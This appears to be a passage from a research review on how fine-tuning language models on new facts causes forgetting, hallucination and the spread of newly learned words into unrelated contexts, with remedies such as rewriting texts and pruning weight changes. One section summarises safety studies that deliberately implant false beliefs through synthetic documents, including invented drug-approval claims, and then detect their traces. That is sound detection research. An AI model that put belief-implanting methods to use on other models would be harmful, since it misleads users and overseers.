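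That baseline of 19.9% is strangely low, since the researchers chose these questions from facts they had classed as HighlyKnown or MaybeKnown. Learning the biographies, or fine-tuning on them, had presumably already lowered the model's accuracy on these questions considerably. "Known" is also a weaker label here than in SliCK, because even the baseline model missed between a third and a half of the held-out questions on most attributes. A repeat with real facts is therefore reassuring. Dang and colleagues trained on four EntityQuestions relations, with 500 questions each, and made one relation unknown at a time. Accuracy on that relation fell by 37% of its baseline value, compared with 3% on the other three and 7% on the broader set of real questions.

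Next, the researchers replaced only part of an attribute's known facts with new ones, starting at 5%. They kept the remaining known facts about that attribute in the training set in the KeepKnown condition and deleted them in RemoveKnown. With 1,000 people to train on, replacing 5% of the majors gives about 50 new facts in both conditions, alongside about 950 known majors in KeepKnown and none in RemoveKnown.

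In KeepKnown, accuracy declined slowly until new facts made up most of the attribute, and then dropped sharply. In RemoveKnown, accuracy was already much lower at the smallest shares of new facts, both on the attribute itself and on the real questions. Questions about known majors give the model practice at retrieving a stored major from a name. If an update damages this retrieval, the loss on those questions rises, and further training counteracts the damage. When every question about a major is about a person the model doesn't know, the data doesn't reinforce this retrieval. Dang and colleagues found that the model's attention to the person's name also decreases as accuracy falls.

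The overall share of new facts therefore predicts the risk poorly. Fifty new facts about majors mixed with 3,000 known facts about other attributes make up less than 2% of the data, yet they do more harm than the same 50 mixed with other facts about majors.

The comparison does not show that new facts alone caused the loss, however, because RemoveKnown also takes away known examples. A model trained on no questions about majors might answer them badly too, but Dang and colleagues describe no run that leaves an attribute out. The timing also suggests that memorising new facts does not explain all of the loss. The model could answer about half of the unknown training questions after three epochs and more than 95% after 20, but the loss on a wholly unknown attribute was already 52% of baseline accuracy after one epoch and was 49% after 20. In PaLM 2-S and in the models of Kaplan and colleagues,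 the loss grew as the model memorised new facts. Here most of it came in the first epoch, so part of it probably has another source, such as the lack of training on known examples or a quickly learned habit of guessing on questions with that wording.

Continued pre-training can cause the same kind of harm as supervised fine-tuning. Dang and colleagues also trained on the questions and answers this way, then counted a held-out fact as known if the model got it right with any of five prompts. A short run did only modest damage. With ten times as much data, training on unknown majors cut accuracy on majors from 55% to 1% and on universities from 66% to 49%. Smaller batches and shorter stretches of text had similarly severe effects on the attribute made unknown. All three changes increase the number of gradient steps, which the researchers think is what matters.

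### Reasoning tasks and shared wording

People seldom want just a fact from a model, so Dang and colleagues built twelve tasks that use the same facts as steps in reasoning, three for each attribute. In the tasks for majors, the model has to name the field a person's major belongs to, decide whether two people's majors belong to the same field, or give every other letter in the first word of the major. The training answers spell out the steps, beginning with the fact itself. In each run, the researchers trained the model on all twelve tasks and on direct questions, using unknown people for one task.

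Accuracy on that task fell by 31 points on average. The largest drop, from 68% to 9%, was in naming the year of the tenth anniversary of someone's death. Accuracy in naming which of two people died first fell only from 91% to 85%, but a guess on that question is right half the time.

Dang and colleagues describe a decline across all their groups of tasks, but by their own figures, accuracy on the other eleven reasoning tasks changed by less than half a point on average. Accuracy on direct questions about the invented people fell more, by two or three points on average. Results varied widely between runs, with accuracy on questions about majors ranging from 16% to 36% across the twelve runs, compared with 30% in the baseline, so some of the change is probably noise.

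Direct questions lost more accuracy than other reasoning tasks about the same attribute. Dang and colleagues suspected that this was because direct questions share more tokens with the text of the altered task. To test this, they wrote new versions of each task that changed its wording, its meaning or both. The examples in the table start from the question "Is the number of Hakam Cheng's birth year an odd number?"

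| Wording | Meaning | Example | Shared tokens | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | The original question | 100% | 25.6% |
| Similar | Same | Is his birth year an odd number? | 97% | 18.8% |
| Similar | Different | Is his birth year an even number? | 89% | 16.6% |
| Different | Same | Does his year of birth, as an integer, count as an odd value? | 62% | 6.7% |
| Different | Different | Another reasoning task about birth years | 52% | 5.9% |

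The loss of accuracy seems to depend more on a question's wording than on its meaning. Changing the wording removed most of the loss even when the meaning stayed the same, but changing the meaning made little difference when the wording stayed similar.

All versions of this test concern the same attribute, and a model still needs to know the birth year to say whether it is odd or even, so "different meaning" is a fairly small difference here. The smallest losses are hard to interpret, since accuracy on other reasoning tasks about the same attribute had hardly changed in the main experiment.

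Still, the finding means that similar wording, rather than similar facts, may explain some of the difference in the earlier work, where PaLM 2-S lost 14 points on its training relations and only about 6 on others. EntityQuestions uses a fixed template for each relation, so two questions about the same relation share nearly all their wording.

### Instruction data and specialised models

Real instruction data is messier than any of these sets, since one answer may contain a dozen claims, some familiar to the model and some not. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) varied the share of known claims in such answers while keeping the prompts fixed. They trained Qwen3-4B on answers to 2,079 prompts from Open Assistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers.

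A stronger model split each answer into claims and wrote five questions about each factual one. The researchers sampled two replies per question from Qwen. They counted a claim as known if at least two questions drew a supporting reply and no more than two drew a contradicting one. They prepared three versions of the training set, in which the factual claims were all known, half known or all unknown. Every version had the same 302 refusals and kept the claims that require no factual knowledge.

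For the test, the models described 500 people with Wikipedia pages and 500 other real subjects from a benchmark called WildHalu. An automatic checker compared each claim with Wikipedia or search results. The shares of supported claims in the table exclude refusals.

| Known claims in training | WildHalu: refusals | WildHalu: claims supported | Biographies: refusals | Biographies: claims supported |
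|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 97 | 84.7% | 214 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 45 | 78.7% | 13 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 22 | 79.0% | 4 | 39.1% |

The model trained only on known claims was more accurate, but partly because it made fewer claims. It declined to describe 214 of the 500 people, most likely obscure ones, which left it with easier subjects. It made 2,679 supported claims in the biographies, compared with 4,268 for the model trained on the half-known set, but the drop in unsupported claims was proportionally larger, from roughly 6,500 to 2,500. All three models were trained on the same number of refusals, so examples of refusal seem to have little effect when the other answers teach the model to make claims about things it has not learned.

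Training on half-known answers reduced accuracy as much as training on wholly unknown ones. In KeepKnown, by contrast, known facts protected the model, possibly because Becker and colleagues mixed known and unknown claims within each answer, so almost every answer with factual content included something the model didn't know. The experiment covers only one model and one dataset, and the answers also differed in length, averaging 16.5 claims in the fully known set and 12.6 in the unknown one. It also measures something different from the question-answering studies. Becker and colleagues did not check which facts the model could state before training, so their results show that training on unfamiliar claims makes a model assert more falsehoods, but not that it forgets what it knew.

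Developers often train small models on answers written by larger ones, which are likely to contain facts the small model lacks. *Exploring the Knowledge Mismatch Hypothesis* (2024) compared 7-billion-parameter models trained on answers from either a model of the same size or a 13-billion-parameter model. After one epoch, the model trained on the larger model's answers got 1,168 of some 17,500 questions wrong, compared with 675 for the model trained on the same-size model's answers. It also gave more correct answers and said "I don't know" less often, so it may just have copied a tendency to attempt more questions. The difference in wrong answers is also not very reliable, because the count for the model trained on the same-size model's answers varied between 426 and 1,072 over five epochs.

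Developers train scientific models on large amounts of specialised text, so these models might show the effect in practice. Abu Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?*, asked 18 models to write paragraphs about 2,500 scholarly concepts and compared seven scientific models with their general-purpose counterparts. One automatic score checks claims against a survey article or encyclopedia entry on the topic. By that score, five of the seven scientific models did worse, with medians 3 to 8 points lower, and the other two showed no significant difference.

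A second score, based on web searches, covered only three of the pairs. Compared with their counterparts, one scientific model did worse, one did better and one had the same median. The second score agreed modestly with human judges, while the first agreed with them barely more often than expected by chance. The evidence for a general decline is therefore weak.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of new facts. One family of scientific models, SciLitLLM, was further pre-trained on textbooks and journals, then trained on about three million instructions, most of them general. Another model, OpenScholar, was trained to answer using retrieved papers but was tested without them. Nobody measured which facts were new to the original models or trained a control model on familiar scientific text. Abu Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for training method or data.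 A decline could come from new facts, a change of style, or the loss of earlier instruction training.

False facts are a special case because they conflict with what a model has already learned. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* describes an experiment on Llama-3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, trained on tens of thousands of synthetic documents containing false claims, such as that cake batter needs frozen butter. A probe then estimated from the model's internal state whether each of 40 simple statements was true. In the larger model, the average gap between the probe's scores for true and false statements narrowed from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78. Training on travel bookings or ordinary assistant conversations left the gap unchanged, but training on mathematics problems narrowed it to 0.75. An unfamiliar subject can evidently have much the same effect as false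 facts, so the result is only weak evidence that false facts damage a model's general ability to tell true from false. The probe also did not measure whether the model's answers got worse.

### Model size

Dang and colleagues repeated their experiment with one unknown attribute on models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The table gives the average loss of accuracy as a percentage of each model's baseline.

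| Model | Epochs | Unknown attribute | Other attributes | Real questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 3 | 49.8 | 1.0 | 10.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 51.9 | 2.5 | 7.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1 | 80.6 | 2.3 | 13.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1 | 74.0 | 2.6 | 9.7 |

The two larger models lost more accuracy on the unknown attribute than the smaller ones, even though the researchers halved the larger models' learning rate. The losses on real questions varied too much between runs to show any trend. In Kaplan and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the 1.5-billion-parameter model ended about 18 points below its control, and the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models only 11 to 12 points below theirs. Larger size alone evidently does not prevent the loss, but these experiments differ too much to show whether size reduces it.

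Even a model with 32 billion parameters is small for 2026, and Dang and colleagues left models of 70 billion or more to future work. The scientific comparison included two models of that size, but it did not control which facts were new. Leading models may well respond differently, because more of the facts they fail to state are already stored in their weights.

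## Priming: a newly learned word appears in unrelated contexts

In one experiment, a language model learned a short invented text that ends with the claim that people mostly associate joy with the colour vermilion. When prompted with "The color of polluted water is", the model then wrote that the water is often a muddy brown, "but it can also be vermilion". It also used the word for sand and human skin, which have nothing to do with joy. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) call this effect priming in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*.

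### What counts as priming

The term "priming" comes from experimental psychology, where it means that encountering one thing changes how a person responds to something related. In 1971 Meyer and Schvaneveldt found that people recognise a pair of words faster when they are associated, like "bread" and "butter". Tulving, Schacter and Stark reported in 1982 that people who have recently read a word are better at completing a fragment of it, whether or not they remember reading it. Priming in language models is closer to the 1982 finding, because the model produces the word when the text it learned from is no longer in its input.

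Some researchers use "priming" for an effect within a single prompt. *Automatic or Controlled?* (2026) measures it as the rise in a target word's log-probability since the word's first occurrence. The word occurs four times, in different sentences with other material in between. The weights don't change, so the effect doesn't carry over to other prompts. Here, priming means a change that training has left in the weights.

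The training is meant to make the model memorize the text. A model has memorized the text about joy if it gives "vermilion" a high probability where the word appeared in that text. Priming is a separate effect, in which the model becomes more likely to produce "vermilion" in unrelated contexts.

Some spread is useful, since a fact is worth little if a model can only recite it in the original wording. A model that suggests vermilion for a painting about joy is applying the fanciful claim it learned, but that claim has no bearing on the colour of polluted water. Sun and colleagues accept that priming can sometimes be desirable, but they don't measure whether the new word is wrong in its new context. For example, another of their keywords is "teacher", which could sensibly complete many sentences about jobs.

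Priming also differs from the loss of a correct answer. A fine-tuned model can name the wrong county for a town without using any word from its new training data. It can also show priming while keeping its earlier answer, as in the sentence above, which still gives muddy brown first. But the two can occur together. In the tests by Sun and colleagues, the keyword often replaced an answer that the model had previously given with high certainty, such as grey for the colour of sand.

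### One strange text at a time

To study priming systematically, the researchers built a dataset called Outlandish. It has four themes with three keywords each:

| Theme | Keywords |
|---|---|
| Colours | mauve, vermilion, purple |
| Places | Guatemala, Tajikistan, Canada |
| Jobs | nutritionist, electrician, teacher |
| Foods | ramen, haggis, spaghetti |

Each keyword has 110 texts, ten for each of eleven grades of strangeness, for a total of 1,320. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote most of the texts. The mildest give true facts, such as that most US states require teachers to have a bachelor's degree. The next grades include boring stories, rambling stories, encyclopedia entries about invented discoveries, and stories with many characters, such as a magician who accidentally summons a singing kumquat. Still stranger grades include tall tales from a friend, fantastical stories, stories from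 faraway lands, and articles full of falsehoods. In one of these texts, a compass measures the temperature of a geyser and its needle points toward the nearest haggis. The strangest texts are fantastical stories with their words in random order.

Each text ends with its keyword, so the rest of the text is the keyword's context. Each keyword appears in 110 texts, which let the researchers compare the effects of the same word in very different contexts.

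The researchers inserted each text into a separate, otherwise ordinary training run. The run either fine-tuned the model on the Alpaca instructions or continued its pre-training on Wikipedia, in batches of eight examples. The Outlandish text replaced one example in each batch for 20 consecutive steps with Alpaca and 40 with Wikipedia. The researchers then tested the model and started again from the original weights with the next text. One pass through the dataset therefore took 1,320 runs, and they made a pass under each of ten conditions. They used two sizes of PaLM 2, FLAN (an instruction-tuned version of PaLM 2), Gemma 2B and Llama 7B.

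The test used unfinished sentences on the keyword's theme. For colours, these included "The color of the sand typically is" and the sentence about polluted water.

### The priming and memorization scores

Both scores divide the keyword's probability after training by its probability before:

priming score = average over test sentences of P_after(keyword | test sentence) / P_before(keyword | test sentence)

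memorization score = P_after(keyword | its original context) / P_before(keyword | its original context)

A score of 1 means no change. The invented numbers below show how the calculation works for "vermilion".

| Context | Probability before | Probability after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original text, up to the keyword | 0.0001 | 0.9 | 9,000 |
| The colour of sand | 0.00002 | 0.004 | 200 |
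| The colour of polluted water | 0.0005 | 0.05 | 100 |
| The colour of human skin | 0.000001 | 0.0009 | 900 |

The memorization score is 9,000. The priming score is the average of the other three ratios, (200 + 100 + 900) / 3 = 400. Human skin contributes most to the priming score, although the model would call skin vermilion less than once in a thousand attempts. Of the three contexts, a user would have a fair chance of seeing the word only with polluted water, which contributes least.

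### Keyword probability predicts priming

Sun and colleagues tested whether eight measurements taken before training, including the text's length, its readability and the model's loss on the whole text, could predict how much a text primes. The best predictor was keyword probability, the probability the model gives the keyword in its original context before training. The less probable the keyword, the stronger the priming. Texts caused very little priming unless their keyword's probability was below about 1 in 1,000. The pattern appeared in every model family, in both sizes of PaLM 2, and during both fine-tuning and continued pre-training.

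This threshold is close to where SliCK would usually label a fact Unknown, since an answer that rare probably won't appear in its 160 samples. Both side effects therefore seem to come mainly from material that the model would almost never have produced by itself. The match is loose, though, because many Outlandish texts don't state a fact that anyone could know, and the researchers found the threshold in their plots rather than deriving it from a theory.

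Very little exposure is enough to produce the effect. When the researchers inserted an Outlandish text once every 20 batches, the relation between keyword probability and priming was clear after three insertions. By then the model had seen about 480 training examples, three of which were the inserted text. The relation also persisted with gaps of up to 50 batches.

Priming was much weaker across themes. After learning a text about vermilion, a model was far less likely to produce the word in sentences about countries or jobs than in sentences about colours, although some effect remained. Training therefore raises the word's probability mostly where a word of that kind would fit. The relation heads that Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda described, which promote answers of the right kind regardless of the subject, could contribute to this, but Sun and colleagues did not look for them.

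When the researchers inserted two texts from different themes into the same batches, each primed about as much as it did alone. This is a small test compared with real fine-tuning sets, which may contain thousands of new facts, many of the same kind.

They also compared training the model on a text with putting the text in the prompt. In the prompt, they introduced each text as a strange but true story, stated that numerous strange consequences follow from it, and gave the test sentence as an example. This wording encourages the model to apply the story where it doesn't belong, but there was still much less priming than after training. The relation between priming and keyword probability was also much weaker, though still somewhat visible for a few keywords such as "electrician". Exposure was unequal, since the model read the text once in the prompt but trained on it 20 times or more.

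Researchers can rarely predict a side effect from the training data alone. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) proposes predicting unintended behaviour before training as a new research task, because neither people nor leading models can reliably spot the warning signs in a dataset. *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors*, a study of narrow training data that changes a model's behaviour broadly, offers no general theory of when this happens and suggests that one may be hard to find. Keyword probability does predict priming, but this is a much narrower problem, in which the researcher already knows which word to watch.

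### Large ratios and rare words

A ratio can be huge while the word remains rare, as the example of human skin shows. Sun and colleagues therefore had PaLM 2 write ten tokens after each test sentence, at temperature 1, and counted how often the keyword appeared. The model used the keyword more often after it learned the text, and the increase was larger for texts with improbable keywords. The rise in probability is therefore large enough to change what PaLM 2 writes, at least for the four keywords tested. For the other models, the main evidence is the ratio.

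Ratios also make keywords hard to compare. If a model already completes a sentence about countries with "Canada" 5% of the time, the ratio for that sentence can never exceed 20. The ratio for "Tajikistan", which starts at a much lower probability, can reach the thousands.

The main result may be an artefact of word rarity. A rare word tends to have a low probability both in its original context and in the test sentences. The priming score is inflated because its denominator is the word's probability in the test sentences. Rare words would then have low keyword probabilities and high priming scores even if every text had the same effect on the model.

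The design of Outlandish makes it possible to rule out the arithmetic of the score as the cause of this relation. All 110 texts for "vermilion" use the same test sentences and start from the same model, so their priming scores have the same denominators. Any difference in score between two of these texts must come from the probabilities after training. Sun and colleagues plotted each of the 12 keywords separately and found the relation within the keyword groups.

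Texts with improbable keywords are also stranger in other ways, so something other than keyword probability might cause the priming. The best evidence against this is that priming fell when the researchers rewrote texts to make the keyword less surprising.

It is unclear why improbable keywords prime more. One obvious possible explanation is the size of the weight update. A model computes probabilities from a raw score, or logit, for each token, and a gradient step pushes the keyword's logit up in proportion to 1 minus the keyword's probability. This factor is 0.99 for a probability of 1 in 100 and 0.99999 for 1 in 100,000, so the first push is almost equally strong on both sides of the threshold. But the model must raise the less probable word's logit much further, because that word's probability has to rise 100,000-fold rather than 100-fold to approach certainty.

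Sun and colleagues considered an explanation along these lines. If memorizing a surprising text takes a larger total change, and that change spills over into other contexts, then priming should grow with memorization. They tracked both scores over the first five gradient steps. Texts that produced larger gains in memorization also produced larger gains in priming in PaLM 2, but not in Llama or Gemma. FLAN also differed significantly from PaLM 2, although the two have the same architecture, so the difference must come at least partly from earlier training. The explanation may be right for PaLM 2, but it can't fully account for models in which keyword probability predicts priming and priming doesn't grow with memorization. They write that the mechanism "still eludes" them.

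The study has other limits. It used only twelve keywords, all concrete nouns or colours. The score counts only the keyword itself, so a model that started describing unrelated things as scarlet after learning about vermilion would not count as primed. The models were also small, with 7 billion parameters in the Llama model and 2 billion in Gemma.

Finally, the score can't distinguish a misapplied fact from a word that has merely become more likely to appear. The shuffled texts in Outlandish make no claim, so a model can't misapply one. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025), which examines methods for changing single facts in a model, reports that a model taught that something "is" or "is not" a certain answer tended to give that answer either way. It did so even when the test sentence contained the "not". In that case, the model had evidently learned to produce the word without learning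 the claim.

### Specificity in model editing

Model editing researchers had been measuring unwanted spread for several years before Outlandish. They try to change one fact in a model's weights without changing anything else. For example, they might make the model answer that the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue was English instead of French. They use the terms specificity and locality for how well an edit preserves everything else, and they measure it in several ways.

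*Fast Model Editing at Scale* (2021) compares the model's probability distributions on unrelated inputs before and after the edit, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when nothing has changed. *Editing Large Language Models* (2023) counts how many predictions on unrelated inputs stay the same. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) tests neighbouring subjects that share the original answer. After the edit that changes Darrieux's native language from French to English, for example, the model should still rate French as more probable than English for Montesquieu. *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (2023) makes this test harder by putting the edited statement in front of the question about Montesquieu.

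These measures can miss changes that the priming score detects. In the invented example, the probability of "vermilion" for sand rose from 0.00002 to 0.004, a priming ratio of 200. If grey was the most probable colour before, it almost certainly still is, so a count of changed predictions would miss the rise, and the model would still pass a test of whether it prefers grey to vermilion. If the probabilities of the other words shrink in proportion, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is only about 0.004. Conversely, a model could forget the colour of sand and start calling it green without any effect on the priming score for "vermilion".

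Sun and colleagues report that priming correlates with locality and with portability, a measure of how well an edit carries over to other uses of the fact. But they had to adapt both measures for free-flowing text, which changed what the measures test. For locality, they train a model on a reworded text and measure how much more probable the keyword becomes in the original. For portability, they do the same after moving the final sentence to the front. Both therefore test whether learning carries over to another version of the same text. Locality usually concerns inputs that should stay unaffected, so the correlation doesn't show that priming agrees with locality in the usual sense.

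Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024) provide a closer comparison in *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing*. They taught models false facts, such as that Steve Jobs founded Microsoft, then measured the probability of the new answer on questions where it was plainly wrong. Some questions kept the subject but changed the relation ("When was Microsoft founded?"), and others kept the relation but changed the subject ("Who is the founder of Amazon?"). The table gives the new answer's average probability in GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion parameters. ROME and MEMIT are editing methods that change only selected weights.

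| Method | Same subject, different relation | Different subject, same relation |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 37.5% | 56.5% |
| ROME | 54.2% | 2.5% |
| MEMIT | 33.5% | 1.0% |

These are absolute probabilities, so the objection about rare words doesn't apply. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model gave the new answer an average probability above 50% on questions about a different subject. The effect varies greatly by model, and the average for GPT-2 XL was 12%. ROME and MEMIT largely kept the new answer from spreading to other subjects, but not to other questions about the same subject. This makes sense because both methods attach the new answer to the subject's internal representation.

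The questions used by Zhang and colleagues are closer to the new fact than those in Outlandish, because they always share its subject or its relation. The sentences about sand and joy share neither, and are alike only in that both call for a colour. The results of Zhang and colleagues therefore show that a new fact strongly affects answers to closely related questions, and Outlandish shows that some of this effect extends to less related ones.

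### Traces of narrow fine-tuning in unrelated text

No other team appears to have repeated the Outlandish experiment. The closest work is on narrow fine-tuning, in which every training example is about the same subject. AI safety researchers use it to deliberately give models false beliefs or odd habits, then test whether others can detect them.

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted false facts in models, mainly Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. For each fact, they had another model write roughly 40,000 documents that treat it as true. One set claimed that Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, had shown strong trial results and won unanimous approval. After training on such documents alone, a model would bring up the implanted subject in conversations where the original model would not. For example, a model mentioned Relyvrio when asked about choosing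 a career in healthcare policy.

This extends the finding to a model ten times the size of the largest open one in the Outlandish study, and to text that a user would actually read. It doesn't test the role of keyword probability, and 40,000 documents are far more training data than one text repeated 20 times. Slocum and colleagues also found that the effect doesn't depend on belief. When they told a model that it had recently learned something false and asked what it was, it named the implanted subject about as often as when they told it the information was true. They attribute this to salience, meaning that the subject is too prominent in the model's internal processing. *Narrow finetuning is different* explains how this could happen: training on narrow data rewards a model for representing the relevant concepts all the time, and it may continue to do so in other contexts.

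Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, looked for priming inside 33 narrowly fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They ran 10,000 samples of ordinary web text through each model before and after fine-tuning, averaged the difference in its internal state over the first few tokens, and decoded that difference into words. Between 20% and 80% of the top 20 words related to the subject of the fine-tuning, although the web text did not. For a model fine-tuned on false claims about baking, the top words included "culinary".

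A further test shows that training produces this shift because the model overfits to what all its fine-tuning documents have in common. The researchers undid the shift along the one direction they had found and left the rest of the model's internal state unchanged. The loss on the fine-tuning documents rose, so the shift had been helping the model predict them. In the Qwen and Llama models, the loss on ordinary web text fell, so the shift had been making their predictions worse there. Gemma gave no clear result on web text. The shift resembles the common shift described in explanations of factual forgetting.

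Varied training data weakens the effect, which supports this explanation. Adding one web document for every ten fine-tuning documents reduced the traces considerably, though it also weakened the implanted belief in one of the three models. Slocum and colleagues also found fewer stray mentions after mixing in an equal number of web documents, and fewer still after starting each implanted document with a special marker that the model was not trained to predict. The broad fine-tuning that turns a base model into a chat assistant left little or no trace.

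However, overfitting to a narrow dataset doesn't fully explain priming in Outlandish. Priming occurred there even though seven of the eight examples in every batch were ordinary instructions or Wikipedia text, which diluted the data more than any of these mixtures did. One possible reason is that the measures differ in sensitivity. A ratio of probabilities can detect changes in the probability of very unlikely words that would barely affect an averaged internal state or a model's conversation.

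Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) provide some support for this in *Diff Mining*. They subtract each word's logit in the original model from its logit in the fine-tuned one at every position in a sample of web text, then count how often each word ranks among the largest increases. In any one context, this difference is the logarithm of the ratio in the priming score plus a constant that is the same for all words, so the method is close to searching for primed words without knowing the keyword. A model with implanted beliefs about cakes and computer code showed increases for "Cake", "Bakery" and the Chinese word for baking, and for fragments of words in capital letters, which came from the headings of the training documents.

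Kocher and colleagues still found words from the fine-tuning subject when the training data contained twice as many web documents as implanted ones. At every mixture, they found more of these words than the method of Minder and colleagues did. They point out that such words may gain probability only among unlikely continuations, which ordinary sampling would rarely produce. Mixing in other text may therefore remove most of the visible effects but leave some of the underlying change.

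OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a similar spread in ChatGPT. After the release of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" became 175% more frequent in ChatGPT's answers. The company traced the increase to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which had rewarded metaphors with creatures in them. That personality produced 2.5% of all responses but two thirds of the uses of "goblin". During training, however, the word's frequency rose by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy instructions as with them. The cause was a reward for a style, repeated over a long training process, so this is not priming by a new fact. Still, the case shows that the size of a ratio is a poor guide to what users will see. An increase of 175% is a factor of only 2.75, which is very small for a priming score, yet a safety researcher at the company had already noticed the word in ordinary use.

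## Two ways to dilute priming

If surprising keywords cause priming, making a keyword less surprising before training should reduce the priming. Sun and colleagues tested this by rewriting the texts that had caused the most priming. They also found, partly by luck, that they could remove much of the priming after training by undoing the largest changes to the model's weights.

### Stepping-stone rewriting

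The first method, which Sun and colleagues call "stepping-stone" augmentation, starts with a text whose keyword has a very low probability. They had Gemini rewrite the text less tersely, without changing its content, so that explanations and a closely related word came before the keyword. The keyword could appear only once, at the end.

In one Outlandish text, a friend has published a book of nonsensical claims, including that "the primary color of a ripe banana is vermilion". A model will put most of the probability on "yellow", so nearly all the surprise falls on the last word. Gemini's rewrite describes the banana as "a bright red-orange color, more accurately described as vermilion" instead of its typical yellow. After "bright red-orange", "vermilion" is a fairly natural continuation.

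Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the model gives "vermilion" a probability of 1 in 100,000 in the original text. The rewrite spreads that surprise over three words, so the model might give "red" 1 in 500, then "orange" 1 in 5, and finally "vermilion" 1 in 40. The product is still 1 in 100,000, so the whole claim is as surprising as before. But no single word now has a probability below about 1 in 1,000, the level below which texts began to prime noticeably. The loss on "vermilion" falls from 11.5 to 3.7.

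The rewriting also tests whether keyword probability causes priming or is only correlated with it, because it raises the keyword's probability without changing the claim. If low probability were only a marker of something else odd about the claim, priming should have stayed about the same.

Sun and colleagues tested stepping-stone rewriting on 48 texts, the four that primed most for each of the 12 keywords. It lowered the priming score by a median of 75% in PaLM 2 and about 50% in Gemma 2B and Llama 7B, and the models still memorized the original texts. The number of texts is slightly uncertain, because the paper's appendix lists these results among those that used only the first four keywords (vermilion, electrician, Tajikistan and haggis), which would make 16 texts.

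A 75% reduction can also leave a lot of priming. A text with a priming score of 400 would still score 100, meaning the keyword would be, on average, 100 times as probable in unrelated sentences as it was before training.

### Extreme cases and other rewrites

The researchers chose the texts that primed most strongly, and extreme scores tend to be milder when measured again. Part of a high score may be due to chance, such as which ordinary examples happened to share the text's batches. Some of it may also come from a quirk of wording that almost any rewrite would remove. Either could make stepping-stone rewriting look more effective than it is.

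Sun and colleagues tested two other kinds of rewriting that help to check this. The first only rewords and rearranges the text, which they tried because earlier research had found that it helps a model learn. The second adds the text's logical consequences, on the theory that a model primes because it hasn't learned what does and doesn't follow from the new claim. The table shows how each version of the banana text ends.

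| Rewrite | What Gemini had to do | End of the example |
|---|---|---|
| Stepping-stone | Explain more, and use a related word before the keyword | "a bright red-orange color, more accurately described as vermilion" |
| Plain rewrite | Keep the style, content and facts (the researchers then shuffled the sentences) | "a fully ripened banana dominant hue is vermilion" |
| Consequences | Describe what would follow if the text were true | "a ripe banana true hue being, in fact, vermilion" |

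Stepping-stone rewriting reduced priming the most. If chance and quirks of wording explained its whole effect, plain rewrites should have worked just as well. Length doesn't explain the difference well either, at least in this example, because the passage about consequences is the longest of the three. But the other two methods also reduced priming somewhat, so part of the 75% reduction probably comes from the choice of texts or from rewriting of any kind. The figure is also weak evidence about typical texts, many of which hardly prime to begin with.

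The evidence that keyword probability causes priming is therefore good but incomplete, as stepping-stone rewriting also changes other things. The banana example mentions that bananas are typically yellow, which may help the model keep giving the ordinary answer. It would help to test the reverse, by taking a text that barely primes and making its keyword harder to predict.

A more serious concern is that the priming may have moved to other words, which the score doesn't count. The rewrite adds "red-orange", which is also a surprising way to describe a banana, and a model trained on it might start describing sand as red-orange. Sun and colleagues suggest extending the measure to synonyms and related terms in future work. The current results show that the method reduces the spread of one word, but misplaced ideas about colour may have fallen by less.

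The method also needs something to use as a stepping stone. A rewrite of the fact that Benedict is in Hubbard County could mention Minnesota first. It is hard to think of a stepping stone to the digits in the medical identifiers that Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi taught to Llama, such as HP:0001251 for ataxia.

Other research on fine-tuning also links very improbable words to unwanted changes. *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning* (2025) found that models lose less ability on other tasks when they train on text written by a language model, and connected this to such text having fewer surprising tokens. Leaving surprising tokens out of the loss gave a similar benefit. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) focuses more narrowly on tokens that are improbable while the model is confident of something else, as when it expects a banana to be yellow and the text gives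 another color. In a pilot study, masking those tokens almost eliminated the loss of general abilities on the researchers' benchmarks.

Both studies measured general abilities rather than priming, so they support the idea only indirectly. Their remedy also doesn't suit new facts. When training is meant to teach the model that Benedict is in Hubbard County, "Hubbard" is the surprising token, and training that skips it doesn't teach the fact. Stepping-stone rewriting keeps the word in the training data and makes it easier to predict.

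### Ignore-top-k pruning

The second method leaves the text alone and edits the result of training. Sun and colleagues call it "ignore-topk", and it works as follows:

1. Save a copy of the model's weights.
2. Train as usual for 20 steps, with the new text in every batch.
3. Subtract the old weights from the new ones to get the change in each weight.
4. Within each group of weights, set the largest 8% of the changes to zero.
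5. Add the remaining changes to the saved weights.

In a group of 100 weights, the eight that moved furthest return to their starting values, and the other 92 keep their new ones. The researchers describe this as pruning gradients, but they prune the total change over all 20 steps, and only once, at the end.

Sun and colleagues first tried keeping only the largest weight changes. Work on model merging, which combines several fine-tuned models into one, had found that these changes hold most of what a model learned. In a method called TIES-Merging, keeping just the top 10% was enough to preserve performance on a task. Sun and colleagues kept the top 15% in PaLM 2 and discarded the rest, but the model still memorized the text and still showed priming. When they kept only the next 15%, or the 15% after that, they found less priming. This gave them the idea of discarding the top changes instead.

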